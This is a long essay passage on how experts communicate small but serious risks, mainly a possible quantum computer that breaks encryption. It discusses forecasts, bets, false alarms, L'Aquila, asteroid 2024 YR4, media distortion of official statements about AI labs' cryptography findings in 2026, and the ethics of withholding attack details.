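A low threshold gives experts a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an expert believes the chance is 10% and the bank should act, but fears that its directors will hear "unlikely" and do nothing. Calling the machine "likely" might lead them to the right decision. In the cr.yp.to blog (2025), Bernstein describes the kind of argument this expert would need to answer, that upgrading has no benefit if quantum computers won't work for the foreseeable future. The better answer is to explain that a precaution can be worth its cost even if the event probably won't happen.

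Exaggeration also misleads everyone whose threshold for acting differs from the bank's. If the expert says 60% to persuade the bank to act, the sports club in the table will spend $40,000 to avoid an expected loss of $8,000. Once listeners suspect that experts inflate their probabilities, they will also discount those that aren't inflated.

Overselling evidence can damage a true warning in much the same way as overselling a probability. Project Eleven, which ran a contest for breaking small keys with a quantum computer, announced the winning 15-bit key as a "512x jump" over the previous public demonstration. Gidney replied that the winning method would have given the same result in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed, because random guesses worked just as well. He agreed that people should take the threat seriously, but thought the contest had probably given sceptics something else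 to mock. The organisers later accepted his criticism.

The pressure can also push estimates down. An expert who thinks migration is a waste of money may be tempted to call a CRQC impossible when "1%, and the cost is too high" would be more honest. A listener can check for this by asking whether the advice would change if the probability were ten times higher or lower.

### Bets

Bets can separate a forecast from advice, because the person betting has no reason to adjust the number for the listener's benefit. Readers can infer a probability from a bet only if they know the odds. To show that he puts the chance of a CRQC by 2035 below 1%, Green would have to offer to pay about $9,900 if the machine arrives by then and collect $100 if it doesn't. In general, someone who will pay *a* if an event happens and collect *b* if it doesn't should think its probability is below *b*/(*a* + *b*).

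We learn less than that from the 2040 wager, which only compares two threats. Hall bet $1,000 on the main wager and another $500 on the one about a weakened lattice scheme, which shows that he cares about the question and which side he favours. Long bets have other drawbacks. Money promised for 2040 is worth less than money today, and a $5,000 donation may matter less to a well-paid cryptographer than the fun of a public argument.

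People also bet to protect themselves. A homeowner who buys fire insurance is betting that the house will burn down, at odds that favour the insurer, and nobody takes this as a prediction. Someone with a lot of bitcoin might sensibly bet *on* an early CRQC while thinking it unlikely, because the winnings would arrive just when the bitcoin lost its value. A migration is also a form of protection, so when a bank replaces its encryption by 2029, outsiders can infer only that it puts the chance above its threshold, which may be as low as 0.5%.

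### The cost of being the one who warned

An expert who warns about a 10% danger will usually look wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert loses one point of reputation if nothing happens and gains five if the danger arrives. At 10% the expected result is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1, a loss of 0.4 points, so keeping quiet is safer. The expert can expect to gain reputation from a warning only if the probability is above about 17%, but the bank needs to hear about any danger above 0.5%.

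A successful warning can look like a false alarm, which gives experts another reason to stay quiet. If a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) appears in 2032 and does little harm because most systems have already migrated to post-quantum cryptography, many people will conclude that the migration was unnecessary. Some people face the opposite incentive. A security official who could lose their job over a missed attack, but may get no blame for a false alarm, may warn about everything. In both cases, the listener learns more about the speaker's incentives than about the danger.

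Experts can protect themselves somewhat by writing down the forecast and the advice separately before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who has put on record that the machine probably won't arrive can't easily be accused of predicting it. For the bank in the example, an expert with Gidney's credence could write:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that by the end of 2029 someone will have a quantum computer able to break the public-key encryption your bank uses today. I advise you to finish replacing that encryption by then, because on your own figures the work would be worth its cost even if the chance were only 1%.

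## Public alarm and false reassurance

Most people who hear a 10% forecast on the news have no cost figures to weigh it against, as a bank would, and experts worry about how they will react. Some experts keep quiet about small dangers because they expect panic, and others tell the public there is nothing to fear. Experiments and disaster research partly support this worry, but they give very little support to either response.

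### Vivid outcomes and neglected odds

How people react to a small chance depends partly on how strongly they can picture the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*) asked some students how much they would pay to avoid a risk of losing $20, and others how much they would pay to avoid a risk of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

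| Risk | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payments roughly followed the odds for the money, but for the shock they rose by less than half when the odds rose 99-fold. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. The shocks and payments were hypothetical, so the exact amounts mean little, but the difference between the two rows is hard to dismiss.

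The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) called this pattern probability neglect, in an article of the same name. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the disease, they offered an average of about $71 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and $194 to remove a risk ten times larger. When he described the cancer as gruesome and painful, the averages were $133 and $241. "Neglect" is slightly too strong a word, since the students did offer more to remove the larger risk, though nowhere near ten times more.

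The format of a number can make an outcome easier to picture. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, compared with 21% when told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. "20 out of every 100" probably makes people imagine twenty violent patients.

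An expert who illustrates a 10% forecast with an emptied bank account should therefore expect people to respond mostly to the example. If, as the same research suggests, people barely distinguish 1% from 99% when an outcome frightens them, understating the forecast as 5% will not reassure them, and it will mislead the people who do use the number.

### Precautions, uncertainty and trust

Announcing a precaution can worry people. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, gave participants a text about the possible health risks of mobile-phone fields. Some versions also described precautions the authorities were taking. Participants who read about precautions tended to see the fields as more dangerous, and some versions lowered their trust in public health protection. They may have taken the precautions as evidence that the fields were harmful.

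A larger experiment in nine countries by Wiedemann and colleagues (2013) found weaker effects. Several kinds of precautionary message raised concern in some countries and had no clear effect in others. The results did not support the common hope that people relax when they hear that the authorities are being careful. Post-quantum migration is also a precaution, so a bank that announces it should expect a few customers to ask what is wrong. But if people had underestimated the danger, the added concern may make their view of it more accurate.

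Experts also fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This favours "10%, and I could defend anything from 5% to 15%" over "10%, though nobody really knows". The evidence is indirect because the experiments dealt with facts that somebody could in principle measure, unlike a forecast about 2030.

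Some people also worry that talk of remote catastrophes draws attention away from present harms, a complaint often made about warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about catastrophic AI risk, about immediate problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Every group was more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

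This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed supply of worry. It may not apply to newspapers and parliaments, which have a fixed number of pages and hours. An expert who fears crowding out other subjects can reasonably worry about editors, but has much less reason to worry about readers.

### False alarms and panic

If a warned-of event doesn't happen, people may ignore the next warning. The strongest evidence comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado deaths across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected. Simmons and Sutter could not observe why, but the obvious explanation is that fewer people took shelter.

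The evidence on hurricanes is different. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 that led to evacuation orders in South Carolina but came ashore further north. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. Residents can see on television that a hurricane was real even if it missed them by a hundred miles, whereas a tornado warning that comes to nothing may leave no evidence that there was ever a threat.

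Stating a probability seems to help. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. A moderate cut in false alarms hardly changed how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. Someone who hears "30% chance of ice" and wakes to dry roads has no reason to feel deceived. By the same logic, Gidney's 10% gives him some protection in 2030 that a warning without a number would not.

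Disaster researchers have also found that mass panic is rare. After the London bombings of July 2005, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) studied accounts from survivors who had been trapped underground in smoke and darkness. Many used the word "panic", but they mostly described fear, queuing and strangers helping each other. Selfish behaviour was unusual. People may flatter themselves in accounts written afterwards, but researchers studying fires and other disasters have reached similar conclusions since the 1950s.

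Bank runs are an exception relevant to anyone who talks about money or encryption. In September 2007, news broke that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding. Officials said the bank was solvent, but customers withdrew about £1 billion in a day. Insurance at that time fully covered only the first £2,000, so each customer had a sensible reason to withdraw before the others did, even after hearing the reassurances. The queues shrank only after the government removed that reason by guaranteeing all deposits. Bitcoin holders are in a similar position if they come to doubt its signatures, because whoever sells first gets the best price.

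### An asteroid that missed

In late December 2024, a telescope in Chile found an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. By the end of January 2025, NASA put the chance of an impact slightly above 1%. On 18 February it reached 3.1%, the highest astronomers had ever published for an object that size or larger. It fell to 0.28% two days later and to 0.004% within a week of the peak.

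Astronomers used the same method throughout, although to many people this looked like a scare followed by a retraction. They can't measure an orbit exactly, so they calculate a long, thin region of space in which the asteroid could be on the date in question. The probability of impact is roughly the share of that region's length that the Earth takes up. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide. If the region is 1,000,000 km long and every point in it is equally likely, the chance is about 1.3%. If new observations shrink the region to 400,000 km and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2%, even though the asteroid has not moved any closer. Shrinking it further to 100,000 km would raise the chance to 12.7%, or drop it to zero if the Earth were now outside.

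For an asteroid that will pass close by, the probability of impact usually climbs until the shrinking region no longer includes the Earth, then drops to nearly zero. The rise is normal, but nobody could have counted on it in advance. When the probability was 1.3%, the Earth had a 40% chance of staying inside the smaller region and a 60% chance of falling outside it. The weighted average of the two resulting probabilities, 0.4 × 3.2% + 0.6 × 0, is still 1.3%. If a forecaster expects tomorrow's estimate to be higher on average than today's, today's estimate is too low.

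The European Space Agency explained in advance that the figure might rise before falling to zero. The official scale for asteroid hazards also helped. Readers who looked up 2024 YR4's rating, level 3 out of 10, could learn from the definition of that level that new observations would most likely lower it to 0. A forecast about a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) could also rise before falling. A good experiment might raise Gidney's 10% to 20% in 2027, and the lack of a machine by late 2029 would then push it towards zero, even if he had made no mistake.

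### An earthquake that came

For several months before April 2009, small tremors shook the Italian town of L'Aquila. A local technician was alarming people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, and on 31 March the government's civil protection agency brought leading scientists to the town for a meeting. One seismologist there said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out completely.

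The public heard a more reassuring message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the agency's deputy head, in a television interview he gave before the meeting began. He said that the scientific community saw no danger, because the tremors were continually releasing energy, which made the situation favourable. When the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and named a local variety. Early on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

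Many residents traditionally left their houses after a tremor and spent the night outside. Relatives of some of the dead said the official assurances had persuaded them to stay indoors that night. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

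Italy prosecuted scientists over reassurance given before an earthquake, although newspapers around the world reported that they had been convicted for failing to predict it. The conviction that survived was of the official who had given the reassurance. His statement that small tremors made a large earthquake less likely would have been wrong even if no earthquake had followed, because seismologists had no good evidence for it, and small tremors generally raise the chance somewhat. Most swarms of small tremors still end without a disaster, so it was true that a large earthquake was unlikely, but that was the wrong thing to stress to people whose precaution meant one uncomfortable night.

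Nobody needed to change their plans because of 2024 YR4, since its possible impact was nearly eight years away and astronomers would know more within weeks. In L'Aquila, by contrast, the danger was immediate, and residents already had an easy way to protect themselves, which was to go outside. The risk might well not have justified evacuating a town of about 70,000 people for an unknown number of weeks, but deciding against an evacuation doesn't imply that people should stay indoors.

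Reassurance can also do damage more slowly. In the 1990s, during an epidemic of BSE (mad cow disease) in cattle, British ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably infected people. The official inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, reported in 2000 that ministers hadn't lied, since they had believed the risk was remote. But it found that they had been preoccupied with preventing an overreaction, and concluded that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". People felt betrayed and had less trust in later government statements about risk.

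### The lattice results of November 2026

Experts on encryption had to deal with alarm and reassurance at the same time in late 2026. Anthropic showed its lattice results to outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before releasing them. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes how speculation grew over those two weeks and came to include false claims that someone had broken RSA. A cryptographer who had seen a "very significant" result posted that it did not concern RSA, but the claims evidently continued.

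Outsiders had only indirect evidence. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, noted that cryptography was missing from the areas of mathematics in which AI had recently produced published proofs, as one would expect if the laboratories were withholding results. He countered that an attack needs a new idea, while many of the famous AI proofs had confirmed what mathematicians already believed. Four days later, US officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about encryption that is in use, so the lack of papers turned out to be better evidence than his counterargument.

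On the morning of 30 November, Germany's information security agency said that its experts were intensively reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048. Tangermann (2026) reported this accurately in the text of *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, but the rest of the article's headline described the agency as warning that "RSA May Have Been Cracked". A security agency should review such a claim even if it thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that the claim is true. Readers of the headline would probably have guessed that the agency's estimate was much higher.

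Anthropic published four papers later that day. One described a quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The attack was important to theorists because, when the number of structured pieces in the lattice is fixed, the computation it needs grows far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. It grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of each piece.

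That formula leaves out enormous factors in the exponent, so it can give a frighteningly low number. The new standards use *n* = 256. With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which ordinary supercomputers can manage. The review panel, CIRG, estimated far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which means an exponent above 125 instead of 8. The standards also become stronger by adding more pieces while keeping *n* at 256, so a result about growing *n* doesn't directly describe them. CIRG called the scale of the attack "galactic" and said that, for the actual standards, it needs vastly more computation than attacks cryptographers already knew.

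Anthropic said, in a statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The two claims are compatible, and each refers to a period of time, so a journalist who quotes only one can't easily turn it into a claim about the other period.

### What officials said two days later

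On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies issued a joint statement on a different matter, saying that AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They assessed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", and they wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly.

The most quoted words in the statement, that the threat is not "immediate and widespread", are ambiguous. The threat could be immediate but narrow, such as an attack that only a few governments can afford. It could also be widespread but some years off, or there could be hardly any threat at all. The agencies may have chosen the phrase because it was accurate without revealing what they knew, but it doesn't tell readers whether to worry this week.

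The next day NIST (2026) wrote that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards" and asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration. These messages are consistent, because NIST is confident in the new schemes and wants organisations to leave the old ones quickly. But NIST did not explain this, so someone skimming the statement might wonder why a confident agency wants people to hurry.

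Reporters made the statements stronger or simpler in several places. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) has the experts' message in its headline but opens with a much more alarming version of the government's warning.

| What the agency said | How a journalist put it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| German experts were reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048 | Tangermann: the agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked" | A check became a warning |
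| Discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use" | Geller: AI models are "getting closer to cracking" the encryption behind all of modern life | "Some" became nearly everything |
| No "immediate and widespread threat" | Otto: "no immediate threat" | The possibility of a narrow, immediate threat disappeared |

Geller's sentence is more alarming than the original. It has some basis, because the agencies did write that the models' mathematical abilities have real implications for digital security, but they didn't say how close anyone was to cracking anything. Otto's shorter version is more reassuring than the original.

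Several outlets used a question as their title. WAER's *Could AI break encryption?* (2026) came out on the day Anthropic published, and Stokel-Walker's *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* (2026) followed three days later. A question can't be false, so an editor can run one without knowing the answer. But "could" and "about to" suggest very different odds. In the usual sense of "could", the answer to WAER's question is yes, while the evidence published by 30 November gave no reason to answer yes to Stokel-Walker's.

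Other headlines reported people's fears. *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026) had a headline that ended with "as cybersecurity fears mount". *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Ferreira, 2026) combined a reassuring fact with an alarming description of how everyone else was reacting, and its summary compared the rumours to cries about wolves that turned out to be sheep. The comparison was fair for the rumour that Anthropic's paper broke RSA. But the article appeared a day after the US agencies had disclosed separate discoveries about encryption in use, when it was much too early to dismiss every warning as a false alarm.

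Not all the coverage was like this. Two days before the government's warning, Otto (2026) published *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, a headline that ended with "not a reason to worry". The full headline matched both the panel's verdict and its advice. Martin's headline was equally calm.

### Two stories that became one

The most harmful confusion was probably about which discovery the government meant. Otto, reporting on the NSA's advisory, wrote that the push followed Anthropic's disclosures about lattices. Matishak and Martin wrote that it wasn't clear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research at all. Their doubt was reasonable, because the agency spoke of companies in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged and urged everyone to adopt them quickly, which an agency alarmed about lattices would be unlikely to do.

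Readers would act differently depending on which version they believed. Someone who thinks the government is worried about lattices has a reason to put off installing lattice schemes, the opposite of what the government, the panel and NIST all advised. Soghoian also thinks the alarm was about the undisclosed results, not the published ones.

News reports even differed on the deadlines. Otto gave 2030 as the new federal deadline for the whole migration. According to Matishak and Martin, the executive order still gives agencies until 2035 to finish and sets earlier deadlines only for the most important systems, 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. A supplier relying on Otto's article would expect to have five years less for the full migration than one relying on Matishak and Martin's.

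Soghoian's main worry about the alarm is that it will lead to a rushed upgrade. Before the year 2000, companies spent years planning and testing repairs to software that stored dates with two digits. He fears that a similar upgrade done in a rush would cost more and could take important systems down while engineers were changing them. Alarm is more likely to do harm through managers' hurried decisions than through public panic, and better information about which systems to change first would reduce that harm.

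People reasonably treat an unusual official step as evidence of danger, as they did with the precautions against mobile-phone fields, and a calm tone can't entirely offset this. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning was "quite rare" and that it had surprised him.

Some of the people who reassured the public had interests of their own. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) told Newsweek's readers not to panic, because Anthropic had described a theoretical advance that would need a vastly more powerful quantum computer, which agrees with the panel. He then recommended hash-based cryptography, arguing that it is less patterned than lattices and so more resistant to AI. He runs a company built on hash-based proofs, so his first point deserves more weight than his second,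 although the panel also wanted a wider choice of schemes.

### How one author's 10% became Google's

A smaller error earlier in the year involved Gidney's own forecast. In her post about the danger to Bitcoin, Neha Narula originally wrote that Google's paper gave a 10% likelihood of a CRQC by 2029, and described the machine as able to break a Bitcoin key in nine minutes. The paper contained no such forecast. Gidney, one of its authors, had given the 10% figure, and for 2030. Narula corrected the post on 3 April after a reader pointed out the mistake.

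One sentence had changed three things. It presented a researcher's personal estimate as a finding of a company's paper, which makes it sound as though a team had calculated it. It moved the date to 2029, which is also Google's deadline for its own migration. If 10% covers three years instead of four, the implied hazard rate rises from 2.6% to about 3.5% a year. It also narrowed the event from any machine that can break today's encryption to a particularly fast one, which must be less likely.

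Narula is a careful writer who was arguing for the same precautions as Gidney, so a writer can make this error without malice or a wish for clicks. The same person produced the paper and the forecast within a few days, and the forecast had no fixed written form for Narula to copy. She also handled the correction well, leaving a dated note to explain what was wrong.

She complains in the same post about a cruder distortion, an all-caps headline claiming that Google said a quantum attack on Bitcoin takes nine minutes and has a 41% success rate. Both numbers apply to a machine that doesn't exist. A Bitcoin payment waits ten minutes on average for confirmation, and the chance that it is still waiting after nine minutes is e^(−0.9), or 41%. So 41% is the chance that such an attack would finish before the payment was confirmed, if somebody had the machine. A reader who isn't told about that condition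 may well take 41% as the chance of losing their bitcoin.

### Writing for an anxious audience

Experts can prevent some of these problems by putting the likelier outcome first. "A quantum computer able to break today's encryption probably won't exist by 2030" is the best short answer to what most people are asking. On its own, though, it has the same defect as the message in L'Aquila, because a bank could think it can wait. Experts should therefore include the advice in the same sentence: "It probably won't exist by 2030, but a 10% chance is high enough that banks should replace their encryption before then."

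People also cope better with a frightening message when it includes something they can do. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message told people how to protect themselves, and there was no group in which such messages generally backfired. Most of the studies dealt with health, where readers can usually act alone. With encryption, most readers can only install updates and rely on their bank to do the rest.

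Different audiences therefore need different instructions. Otto reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up migration, and most others to improve their general security and take "a measured approach" to migration. Ryan advises organisations already using the new schemes to "do nothing for now", and even that is useful when it comes with a reason.

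An expert should also say in advance what would change the estimate. During the rumours about RSA, the tracker on America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) rated the evidence "low" and listed what would raise it. A published method or a laboratory's statement would make it "mixed", a check by outside cryptographers or a repeatable demonstration would make it "credible", and only broken keys of real size would make it "confirmed". Readers could then judge whether a celebrity's new post was news. But the tracker rates public evidence, not probability. The rating would still be "low" if a laboratory broke RSA in secret, so anyone using such a scale should explain the difference.

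The tracker also recorded that Aaronson, whose remarks had fed the rumours, wrote on 27 November that the breakthrough he had specific information about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". This clarification came two days after the post it qualified, and other people had already copied the more exciting version.

Somebody will quote one sentence of any public statement without the rest, so the expert can prepare a sentence that makes sense alone. One test is to imagine how a hurried editor would report each sentence if it were the whole statement. "We cannot rule out a quantum computer that breaks encryption by 2030" fails because the headline would mention broken encryption but leave out the odds. To avoid Narula's error, the expert can also include the speaker, the event and the date in the sentence: "Craig Gidney personally estimates a 10% chance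 that by 2030 someone will have a quantum computer able to break today's encryption."

Interviews are harder to control, since the reporter may supply the memorable line. The wine was a reporter's friendly suggestion, but people remember that De Bernardinis agreed to it. An expert with Gidney's forecast should expect somebody to ask, "So we can all relax?" A safe answer would be: "Keep your phone and computer up to date. Banks and software companies have to do the rest, and they should finish by 2029."

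## Warning when the reasons cannot be published

Sometimes an expert can warn of a breakthrough but can't explain the evidence, because the explanation would help attackers. In December 2025, Aaronson ended a blog post by comparing research on breaking encryption with early research on the atomic bomb. Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner published their explanation of nuclear fission in *Nature* in February 1939, but when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated in March 1940 how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, they passed the result on only through military channels.

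Aaronson expected that people who estimate how many qubits it takes to break real-world encryption would at some point stop publishing their estimates, to avoid helping adversaries. He added that this point might already have passed. He wanted readers to see how urgent the switch to post-quantum encryption was, and called this "the clearest warning that I can offer in public".

A reader of the post asked how an organisation able to build a quantum computer could fail to know how to use it. That is a good reason not to bother hiding Shor's algorithm, but a weaker reason not to hide improvements to it. A more efficient attack works on a smaller machine, so an adversary who learns of it could succeed sooner. A bigger problem with the comparison to 1940 is that Frisch and Peierls only had to convince one government, whereas millions of organisations have to replace their encryption, and nobody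 can tell all of them in private.

### What a reader can infer

Taken literally, Aaronson's warning leaves open whether anyone was holding back an estimate. But "the clearest warning that I can offer in public" suggests that he could have said more in private. A reader can ask how much likelier he was to write it if a secret estimate existed. Suppose the reader starts with a 20% chance that someone is hiding a much cheaper attack, and thinks Aaronson would write such a warning with a probability of 60% if so and 15% if not. The chance then rises to

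(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%.

If he would write the same warning every December whatever he had heard, it should stay at 20%.

Gidney had already found a way to make quantum attacks on elliptic curves ten times more efficient around the middle of 2025, but he had not yet published it. Aaronson later wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that an early heads-up about Google's results had made him think of Frisch and Peierls. He didn't say when he got the heads-up, so readers can't tell whether the December warning came from inside knowledge or a good guess.

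A speaker's record can partly make up for missing reasons, especially if the speaker separates what they know from what they have heard. Aaronson (2026) made this distinction in *Every call* on 27 November 2026. He had specific information that AI companies would soon release a major theoretical result on code-breaking that posed no imminent danger. He had also heard rumours of dangerous breaks, which he took seriously because many earlier rumours about the companies' mathematics had proved correct, and because it would be "astonishing" luck if every current scheme survived.

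Anthropic published its lattice results three days later, so his specific claim was right. The rumours were partly right. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, but they denied any immediate threat. If nine in ten of someone's claims to have specific information prove correct, the next one deserves a credence of about 90%, but that record doesn't apply to the rumours they repeat.

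Track records are also less impressive when the claims are vague. Aaronson's earlier remark about "one or more bombshells" could have come true in many ways. Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026) described the same remark as both "likely" and "virtually certain", so a reader of that article alone couldn't tell how confident he had been.

Experts who know a secret also have to decide how to answer when people ask about it. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that he had refused to lie to readers who asked him directly. Saying "no comment" protects a secret only if the expert also says it when there is nothing to hide.

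### Google's sealed proof

In March 2026 Google tried to give outsiders something they could check without revealing the attack. Gidney had planned to publish his improvement as usual but met objections, and the team compromised. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published the computing resources the attack would need in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, but withheld the quantum circuits, which are the detailed instructions for carrying it out.

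The researchers thought the field had reached the stage where it was "prudent to stop publishing details". People who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker and allow time for a repair before publishing. Replacing the world's encryption takes much longer than repairing a program, so the usual waiting period is too short. But defenders needed to know that the attack now required fewer resources.

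*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains why Google did not publish an unsupported estimate of the quantum computing resources needed to break a cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that it is easy to break can itself be an attack, even if the claim is false.

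Google's team used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. They released a program that takes a hidden circuit, runs it on thousands of test inputs and counts the resources it uses. The program accepts the circuit only if it passes the tests and stays within the stated resource limits. Google then published a proof that the program had accepted its circuit, and anyone can check that proof without seeing the circuit. The test inputs depended on a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so the team couldn't simply choose inputs that the circuit happened to handle well.

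This is much better evidence than a bare assertion, but it covers only part of the claim. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits also depends on assumptions about hardware, and the proof can't show when anyone will build the machine. The checking program can contain mistakes too. Keegan Ryan found bugs, since fixed, that would have let it accept circuits that didn't work.

The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Schrottenloher published everything so that readers could reproduce the work, and left the debate about secrecy to others.

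Gidney congratulated him the same day. He hadn't expected the secret to survive the year, because the team's own earlier papers contained the key ideas and Schrottenloher had only to combine them. He also gave three reasons why this kind of proof would fail again:

- Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a question by a hundred.
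- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics as a student because he thought they were homework.
- The proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten for the method.

He concluded that "we should just publish openly". This is persuasive for quantum attacks, since a two-month delay achieves very little when nobody has a machine that can run them. The security experts Aaronson most respects had told him the same in the spring, when they rejected his comparison with Frisch and Peierls. They added that if publication frightened people still using vulnerable systems, perhaps that needed to happen.

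Gidney's first two reasons count against announcing that you have a secret, but not against keeping completely quiet. One secret that earlier papers gave away is also weak evidence about how long a better-hidden one would last. But a reader of Aaronson's blog recalled another case, from 2017, in which someone announced an attack on ordinary encryption without the details and someone else worked out the attack within a week.

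### The findings withheld in December 2026

A short delay is worth more when an attack needs only ordinary computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in encryption that people use, and kept the details private.

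*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies had been talking to the US government since the summer about their unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal, 2026). VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies agreed.

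In a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, the two companies confirmed that the government's warning three days earlier had referred to their withheld findings, not to the lattice papers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They didn't mention the reported request for a pause.

The companies named no algorithm, but readers can narrow the possibilities. They said that NIST's new standards were unaffected and that moving to them was the solution, so the weaknesses are probably in RSA, elliptic curves or something closely related. Cook had pointed out that these schemes have a lot of mathematical structure that a new discovery could exploit. AES has much less, and few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten it. Attackers can make the same inference, so withholding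 the algorithm's name probably hides less from them than withholding the method does.

Leaving out the name also created uncertainty. *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (Torpey, 2026) describes "a lot of hysteria" about what was broken, and cites bitcoin's fall below $50,000 on 4 December as the clearest sign of that uncertainty. Even after the joint statement, bitcoin's owners couldn't tell whether the weaknesses affected its signatures.

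Readers also could not tell how serious the findings were. On 2 December the NSA called them "a significant threat" in its own statement, but in a joint statement that day it and two other agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both statements could be true, but outsiders cannot check without the details.

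The companies' own behaviour is more informative. They moved the deadline for their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with an earlier deadline for critical systems. Migrating sooner is expensive, so the change shows they take the danger seriously. But, like any migration, it doesn't show how likely they think an attack is.

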